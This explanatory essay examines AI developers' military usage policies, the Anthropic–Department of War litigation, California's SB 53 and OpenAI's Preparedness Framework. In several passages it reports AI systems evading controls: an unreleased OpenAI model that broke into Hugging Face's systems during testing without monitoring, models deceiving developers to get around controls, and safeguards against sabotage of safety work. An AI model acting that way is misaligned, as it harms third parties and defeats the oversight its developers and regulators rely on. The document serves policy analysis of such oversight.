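Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On 10 January OpenAI published a rewritten policy without the words "military and warfare". The new policy still prohibited using OpenAI's services to harm oneself or others, with "develop or use weapons" as one example.

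OpenAI described the rewrite as clearer and more specific to each service, and did not announce that it had lifted a ban. Sam Biddle reported the missing phrase two days later in The Intercept, under the headline *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*. A spokesperson told him that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, such as not harming others. OpenAI later added that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It said the old wording had left unclear whether such work was allowed.

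That is a fair reason to change the policy. A total ban on military use would also stop an army hospital from summarising patients' notes, and few critics of military AI object to that. But it doesn't justify describing the change as a matter of clarity. The old rule forbade nearly everything an army might do with ChatGPT, most of it legal, and the new one allowed logistics, translation, planning and much intelligence work. Zhu found that many companies explain changes to their safety frameworks just as unclearly.

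The new wording was also less clear on the hardest cases, such as whether an analyst who asks ChatGPT to rank possible targets is using a weapon. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the arms company Anduril on systems that defend against drones, and said this complied with its policies because the systems were not designed to harm people. Under the old wording, OpenAI would have struggled to let a customer do the same work.

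### How a usage policy is enforced

Customers agree to a usage policy by contract as a condition of using the model. If the developer finds a breach, it can warn the customer, suspend the account, end the contract or sue. It can also do nothing or agree to waive the rule.

Members of the public have much less power to enforce a developer's policy. American courts generally let only the parties to a contract enforce it, along with any outsiders the parties meant to give that right, and software terms routinely say there are none. Suppose a police force breaks a developer's policy by using its model to track a journalist. The journalist may have a claim against the police under some other law, but she could not normally use the policy to make the developer cut the police off, because it records only what the police promised the developer.

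Enforcement also requires the developer to know what the customer is doing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, describes three ways Anthropic protects its commercial models. Anthropic trains Claude to behave well, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept the usage policy.

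Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has much weaker monitoring. The monitoring assigns risk scores to prompts but cannot intervene. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the department's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has it. Lin calls the usage policy for military work "a purely contractual limit".

The earlier arithmetic also applies to the customer. If losing Claude would cost the department $200 million, the maximum value of its 2025 agreement with Anthropic, and Anthropic had a one-in-fifty chance of discovering and proving a forbidden use, the expected cost of breaking the rule would be only $4 million. Both numbers are assumptions, and officials may honor a contract simply because they signed it. But Anthropic depended heavily on the department's good faith, and the public could not check on either of them.

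Training a model to refuse certain requests can enforce a rule when contracts can't, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a breach. But it is a crude method that may also stop a public health agency from doing its job. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

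### Private exceptions to public rules

A published policy describes what an ordinary customer may not do, but large customers can negotiate different terms. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that it had written exceptions into its contracts with selected government agencies to let them use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis. It kept its bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations.

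Lin found that by January 2026 the policy for the department's suppliers went further, permitting offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection as well as analysis. Anthropic had good reasons to treat a vetted agency differently from an anonymous user, and it had told the public in 2024 that exceptions existed. But someone who read only the public policy in 2026 would have badly misunderstood what the American military could do with Claude.

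OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 includes the exception in the rule itself, barring national security and intelligence work unless OpenAI has reviewed and approved it. This is more candid because readers can see that exceptions are possible, but they can't tell how many projects OpenAI has approved. Both companies could publish the rules they have relaxed and the type of customer concerned, without naming any operation.

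### What the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a term letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, both of which had been in the department's policy from the start.

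In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defended the ban on mass surveillance on moral grounds, while supporting lawful foreign intelligence. He argued that the law had not caught up with AI, because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a picture of any person's life. He defended the ban on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, mainly on practical grounds. Such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, he wrote, but today's models were not reliable enough to run them.

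Both bans forbid things that the law allows. Amodei's example of purchased records is legal. The department's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not prohibit them. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires testing, and senior officials must review many such weapons before the department develops or fields them. The central cases of Anthropic's bans are clear enough, though Amodei does not say how many people an agency must watch before its surveillance counts as "mass".

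At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. He refused on 26 February and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

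### The punishment

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

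Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers asked it what the designation meant for them, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic tried to reassure its other customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

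Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence that it meant the bans. Few AI companies have given up so much to keep a published restriction, and Anthropic had just abandoned its promise to pause, so critics could reasonably have expected it to give in here too. The refusal does not prove that the bans worked, because Anthropic couldn't see whether the department obeyed them.

The department's case relied mostly on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael complained that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 the company had suggested that the department could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its two bans. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but it gave the department more reason to complain of a veto, because an officer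 would have to call a supplier during an operation instead of knowing in advance that a use was forbidden.

Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to press accounts in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

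### Two statutes and two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, hear challenges under one of the two laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the narrower law |
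| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the broader law |
| 27 August | Federal district court, San Francisco | Ruled all three of the blocked measures unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the broader law, by two votes to one |

The narrower law concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. Lin found no basis for thinking Anthropic would do this. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with treating Anthropic as a potential saboteur. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing. She also stressed that the department was free to choose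 another supplier.

Michael replied that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right, because Lin's ruling did not cover the second law.

In the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas read that 2018 law to cover the risk that anyone may manipulate a product to deny some of its functions. The definition, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic answered that it had no remote off switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't use old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the majority worried that overly constrained models could shut down and cause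 military operations to fail.

The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the rulings are compatible on that point, but they are harder to reconcile on motive. Lin decided that Anthropic's public criticism drove the government's actions, while the majority decided that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Lin reviewed Trump's and Hegseth's orders as well as the designation, and the posts that contained those orders, which included the phrases "arrogance" and "woke company", are the best evidence of retaliation.

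Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that the 2018 law addressed deception and sabotage and did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat. In the earlier arithmetic, the ruling raises *c*, the cost of keeping a restriction, for every developer that sells to the military.

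On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its main argument, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, is that American companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but the other judges could draw on Henderson's dissent.

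### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached a deal with the department on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announced three "red lines" that prohibited using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

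OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the main clauses, which let readers check that claim. The first clause lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic refused. The weapons clause bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The limit on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already need a human's approval. OpenAI's red lines are therefore much broader than the clauses meant to protect them.

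The original surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities. An agency that buys location records from a data broker could say that its monitoring is constrained, or that information for sale isn't private.

OpenAI improved the contract on 2 March. The new language bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". It adds that the department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought commercially. Amodei had described surveillance with purchased data as legal and dangerous, so the amended contract does seem to forbid something the law allows. The department could still argue from the opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", that the clause only restates the law. But the mention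 of purchased data would then have almost no effect, which is a good reason to reject that reading. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a bigger gap, because an agency might collect a great deal of information about Americans while looking for foreigners.

OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. This is the easiest limit to apply because it depends on who is using the system, not on what they intend. But it is not in the contract language that OpenAI quoted, and a new agreement could remove it.

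| Text | Prohibition, in brief | Does it forbid anything lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Building weapons, or technology mainly meant to injure people | Yes |
| Google, 2025 | None; oversight and due diligence in line with international law and human rights | Hardly anything |
| OpenAI's usage policy before January 2024 | Military use of any kind | Yes, a great deal |
| OpenAI's usage policy from January 2024 | Developing or using weapons | Yes |
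| Anthropic's terms for the department | Lethal autonomous warfare; mass surveillance of Americans | Yes, in both cases |
| OpenAI's agreement, February 2026 | Autonomous weapons where human control is already required; "unconstrained monitoring" | Little or nothing |
| OpenAI's amendment, March 2026 | Deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Probably |

A contract clause that repeats the law can still be useful. If the department used OpenAI's models to break the law, it would also break its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI says it could then terminate the contract, but does not expect to have to.

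The company also says that these clauses refer to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they exist today, so the present standards would continue to apply even if the government loosened them. This would be valuable because the department can rewrite its own directives. But the published wording only partly supports the claim. The contract cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023, but it does so in a sentence about testing. The clause that limits autonomous weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date. Unless another part of the contract ties that clause to today's rules, the department could argue that it means whatever policy is in force at the time.

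### OpenAI's case for technical safeguards

OpenAI's best defence is that contract terms are only part of the protection. It runs the models in the cloud on its own terms, with what it calls a safety stack, which includes classifiers that flag or block certain requests. It can update the classifiers and use them to check independently whether anyone has crossed a red line. Engineers with security clearances work with the department, and safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI argues that other developers reduced their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies.

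Lin's findings support part of this criticism. Anthropic had the stricter prohibitions but could not monitor or stop the department's use of Claude. A weaker ban that someone monitors may prevent more abuse than a stricter one that nobody can check. Amodei disagreed, and in a leaked memo to his staff he called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He soon apologised for the memo's tone.

OpenAI's safeguards also have limits. OpenAI says a cloud-only service can't power fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on an "edge" device, meaning a computer in the weapon itself. This is plausible for a drone whose radio link is jammed, but a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to a weapon that still has a connection. Classifiers may catch an explicit request to do that, but would be less likely to detect surveillance that an analyst has split into a hundred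 ordinary questions about names and addresses.

The agreement also contains a conflict that OpenAI doesn't resolve. The department may use the system for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack. The published clauses don't specify which term prevails if a classifier blocks a lawful request.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes that conflict riskier for OpenAI. The majority held that Anthropic could deny the department some functions through later versions of a model, even though it could not access a model once the department had it. OpenAI can update its filters while the department is using the service, so on the majority's reading of the 2018 law, it has at least as much of the power that made Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI is in less danger mainly because it accepted the department's terms.

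Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that Jeremy Lewin, a US official, said OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic rejected. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic couldn't reach the same deal. It asked the Defense Department to make its terms available to every developer and told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk. Employees of OpenAI and Google, in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

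### Should companies set these limits at all?

Someone can approve of Anthropic's bans and still object to the company imposing them, because voters cannot remove the head of an AI company as they can a president. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the American people. It adds that a supplier's power to withhold critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. A company that refuses to help with surveillance might later refuse to support a particular war.

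Amodei accepts part of this, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he replies that declining to sell a product for two purposes is different from commanding an army. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the department could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

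That reply is convincing when several suppliers offer similar models, as they did in 2026. It would be weaker if one company were far ahead of the rest, because its refusal would determine what the military could do. Even then, the argument from democracy would more easily justify buying from another supplier, or perhaps compelling supply under a statute, than barring the company from unrelated business.

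Another problem with treating "all lawful uses" as the democratic option is that, in practice, the term leaves many of the limits to the department itself. Officials can change Directive 3000.09, a department policy, without a vote in Congress, and Congress has not decided whether agencies may use AI to combine the records they buy about Americans. If elected representatives should set the limits, the natural remedy is a statute on autonomous weapons and purchased data. It would bind the department and every supplier, and it could give people under surveillance a right to sue, which no usage policy does.

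## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework under California law

California's statute on the safety of advanced AI requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but sets few safety standards of its own. A company that breaks a promise in its framework may therefore also break the law. In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking the law in this way. In May, OpenAI published a second framework to serve as its legal one, but kept its most demanding promise only in the first.

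### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, and an analysis for the California Legislature described the new approach as "very light-touch". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, no other state had passed a law specifically on frontier AI safety.

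*California SB 53* (2025) covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties and all its fines apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

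| Subject | What a large developer must do |
|---|---|
| Framework | Publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights |
| Changes | Review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons |
| New models | Publish a report with each release that summarises the risk assessment and any outside evaluators' part in it |
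| Internal use | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally |
| Honesty | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its framework |
| Incidents | Report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
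| Whistleblowers | Provide an anonymous internal channel, and not punish risk staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation |

The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Employees can sue over retaliation, but customers, rivals and campaigners cannot sue under the law.

The honesty rule comes close to banning safety washing, at least for the most serious risks, because it covers statements that are misleading but not false. It excuses statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

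The incident rule is narrow and mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes. A break-in at another company's systems that hurt nobody would usually count only if, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, the model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

### The company still writes the rules

Legislators chose the ten topics, but each developer decides what to promise about them. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier, writes that it will not release a model that scores above 60% on a virology test until an outside laboratory approves the model's safeguards. A rival writes that it applies whatever safeguards it considers appropriate. Both companies then release equally dangerous models with equally weak filters and no outside approval. Larkfield has plainly broken its framework. To show that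 the rival broke its own, the attorney general would have to prove that the rival did not really consider its filters appropriate.

xAI's framework changed in this direction. The attorney general could have compared test results with its two numerical limits, but the judgment of "acceptable" risk that replaced them in June 2026 is much harder to prove false. Nothing in the law stopped this change, and the 30-day rule allows a company to change its text first and explain afterwards.

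SB 53 does limit how vague a framework can be. A framework with no thresholds would not comply, and the honesty rule also covers companies with vague frameworks. The reporting duties make a breach easier to discover, which raises *p* in the earlier arithmetic, although a $1 million fine adds little to *L*. But a developer that wants to avoid fines still does better with loose wording than precise wording.

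### High and Critical

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, still appears to be the latest, although OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three kinds of dangerous capability for OpenAI to track and sets two thresholds for each.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
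| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
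| Self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or for several months produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

When a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect it against theft and, before deployment, have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

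Keeping the promise to halt would be expensive, and the promise applies even to a model that OpenAI never intends to sell. However, version 2 contains no Critical standard, so OpenAI would itself write the standard it had to meet before resuming. The Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal review body, makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The board can reverse the decision, but no outsider has to approve it.

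"Sufficiently minimize" is also vague. An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company but objected that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work. A filter that stops 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon and one that stops 70% could both count as sufficient, depending on who judges.

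The April 2025 version added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

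The clause is better than a silent exception because it requires public acknowledgement. The requirement to keep safeguards more protective than the rival's is weak, because almost any filter is more protective than none. The main restraint is the judgment about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself. A statute that requires a company to follow its own framework also allows the exceptions in it, so a developer that used such a clause properly would still be following its framework.

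### One sentence and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes this as the company's first launch to be treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, so the rating was a precaution.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards its framework requires, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety work (Fortune, 2026). If so, OpenAI might have broken SB 53 by failing to follow its framework. It might also have broken the honesty rule, since the system card implied that the required safeguards were active.

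The dispute is about one row of a table in the framework. Among the safeguards for High cybersecurity, OpenAI lists protection "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But in the neighbouring column, which describes the danger, it writes that models able to bypass its controls could undermine its other safety work "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause severe harm, without a person directing it.

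The Midas Project interprets the framework as requiring the safeguard for any model rated High. OpenAI replied that the safeguard is required only if the model also has long-range autonomy. The company told Fortune that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

The Midas Project has the better reading of the text, for several reasons:

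- OpenAI put the words about autonomy in its description of the risk and left them out of the requirement.
- In an appendix, OpenAI lists a lack of autonomy as one way to show that its protection against misalignment is sufficient. It would be odd if the same fact also meant that the requirement did not apply.
- The 2025 critique had already observed that cybersecurity was the only category to trigger this kind of safeguard, and its author had no stake in a dispute that was still ten months away.

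OpenAI's reading also makes practical sense, because a model that cannot act alone for long is much less likely to escape its controls. The requirement concerns large-scale use inside the company, so selling the model to customers would not by itself trigger it. Another table in the framework seems to help the Midas Project, because it requires a report on misalignment safeguards for models rated High in any category. But OpenAI headed that column "Potential response" and put the sentence in the row on long-range autonomy, so the sentence could apply only to models with that capability.

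On the stricter reading, OpenAI might have complied by documenting tests that showed the model lacked long-range autonomy. The practical question may therefore be how much evidence OpenAI had to produce before relying on that conclusion. The question is fair because OpenAI also advertises in the system card that the model can take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". That does not prove long-range autonomy, since the user can steer the model as it works.

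In court, the attorney general would also have to show that the Preparedness Framework counted as OpenAI's framework under the law in February, three months before the company published a separate one. OpenAI could argue that it described its safeguards in good faith, which would be a defence to the charge of misleading the public but not to the charge of breaking its framework.

The ambiguity also benefits OpenAI, which created it. California courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks, though legislators could add one. OpenAI could also have removed the ambiguity for future models by moving the words about autonomy to the next column.

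### A separate document for the law

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 and named it as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
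| Harm it covers | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Dangers it covers | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control |
| Duty at the top level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | No special duty |
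| Exception for a rival's conduct | Yes | No |
| Changes | A yearly review, with no deadline for publishing reasons | Reasons for material changes within 30 days |

The legal document is better in several respects. It covers smaller disasters and more kinds of danger, has no escape clause, and names the two OpenAI subsidiaries responsible for compliance in the United States and the European Union.

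OpenAI copied its definition of Critical cybersecurity capability into the top tier of the new document almost word for word, but left out the duty to halt. The new document instead has a general rule that OpenAI will not deploy a model while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", and may approve continued development when the risk falls within them. The company decides what is acceptable. If it ignored the duty to halt today, the attorney general would struggle to show that it had failed to follow its legal framework.

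SB 53 gives some protection if OpenAI lies about its voluntary promise to halt development, but little if it openly breaks the promise. If OpenAI said it had halted a model's development when it had not, that could be a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

Anthropic had already separated its documents in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers good practice. Separating them is sensible because a developer that risks a fine for every missed goal will set fewer ambitious goals, and a voluntary policy lets it try out ideas that legislators might later adopt. But it also means that the attorney general can't enforce most of the promises people discuss most, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's halt. Companies could reduce the confusion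 by stating whether each major promise in the voluntary document is legally binding.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law, so it also relies on developers' own frameworks. It is stricter about incidents, which companies must report within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that legislators originally passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever they had written in their frameworks. The negotiated changes removed that ban.

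The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Signatories write a safety framework, send it to the European Commission's AI Office, and agree to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable under the framework's criteria. Companies set these criteria themselves, but the regulator sees the full document and can question it. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The public sees only a summary of OpenAI's European framework. Complying with the Code also doesn't guarantee safety. METR (2025)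 published a template based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, with sample wording and blanks to fill in, and warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

### The slowdown of August 2026

OpenAI soon faced the question of whether its promise to halt applied. In the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the model seemed to have met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI has not classified the model as Critical.

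On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in a different model, Astra. It tightened security and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

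OpenAI went further on 18 August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and put its largest frontier training run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) and *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) also reported the pause.

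OpenAI also began to require closer monitoring of its most capable models, which adds about 20% to the computing power a job needs. If that means a job that used 100 chips now uses 120, monitoring takes a sixth of the total. The resources a safety measure requires are rarely this clear. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

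OpenAI later formally designated Astra as Critical, in its *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September. It released Astra on 3 September, with protections against harmful cyber activity that its *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly stronger.

This is good evidence that a safety framework can influence an expensive decision. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, and it cited the framework as a reason. The duty to halt was not in its legal framework by then, so fear of a $1 million fine is unlikely to explain the decision.

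The evidence has limits, however. In August OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new controls, not the model's entire development. OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face breach, which would have given any company reason to slow down even without a framework. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after the first warning. That may have been enough time to build good safeguards, but OpenAI itself wrote the standard and decided that it had met it.

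OpenAI also missed its 2025 forecast that it would update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, and two weeks later it rated Astra under the existing thresholds. OpenAI had written only that it expected to make the update, so it did not break a promise. But the update was supposed to prepare the company for this situation, and without it OpenAI had to work out its Critical safeguards in a few weeks, when the product was already finished.

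### David Robinson's objection

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, left the company that autumn (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and called for the kind of rigour that nuclear plants require. He repeated his charge that OpenAI's "culture is broken" in an interview with NPR (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

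Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems in steps and fixing problems as they appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face breach as an example.

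A law like SB 53 can't easily address his criticism. The attorney general can check whether OpenAI published a report and followed its framework, but a company can do both while its staff rush from one launch to the next. The law's whistleblower rules protect risk staff who report to the attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to investigate or fix the problem, so they don't cover an essay in a magazine.

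Robinson's position gives his account weight, although it is one person's view and he did not need to show a specific violation to make his case. OpenAI answered that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. The August slowdown partly supports that answer, because the company gave up training time and computing power to improve monitoring. It also supports Robinson, because OpenAI required the monitoring only after an unmonitored model had broken into another company.

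## Safety statements in consumer protection law

A company can usually stay silent about how much it cares about safety, but if it makes a statement to attract customers and the statement misleads them, it can be liable. Laws against deception are much older than AI, and they cover everyday harms that SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk leaves out. By mid-November 2026, at least ten states had sued OpenAI under such laws.

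### The deception test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In its *Policy Statement on Deception* of 1983, a letter to Congress that still guides the agency, it defined deception by three elements:

- A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead. The FTC doesn't have to find a customer who actually believed it.
- The consumer it would mislead is acting reasonably in the circumstances. If a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
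- The claim is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and also claims about health or safety.

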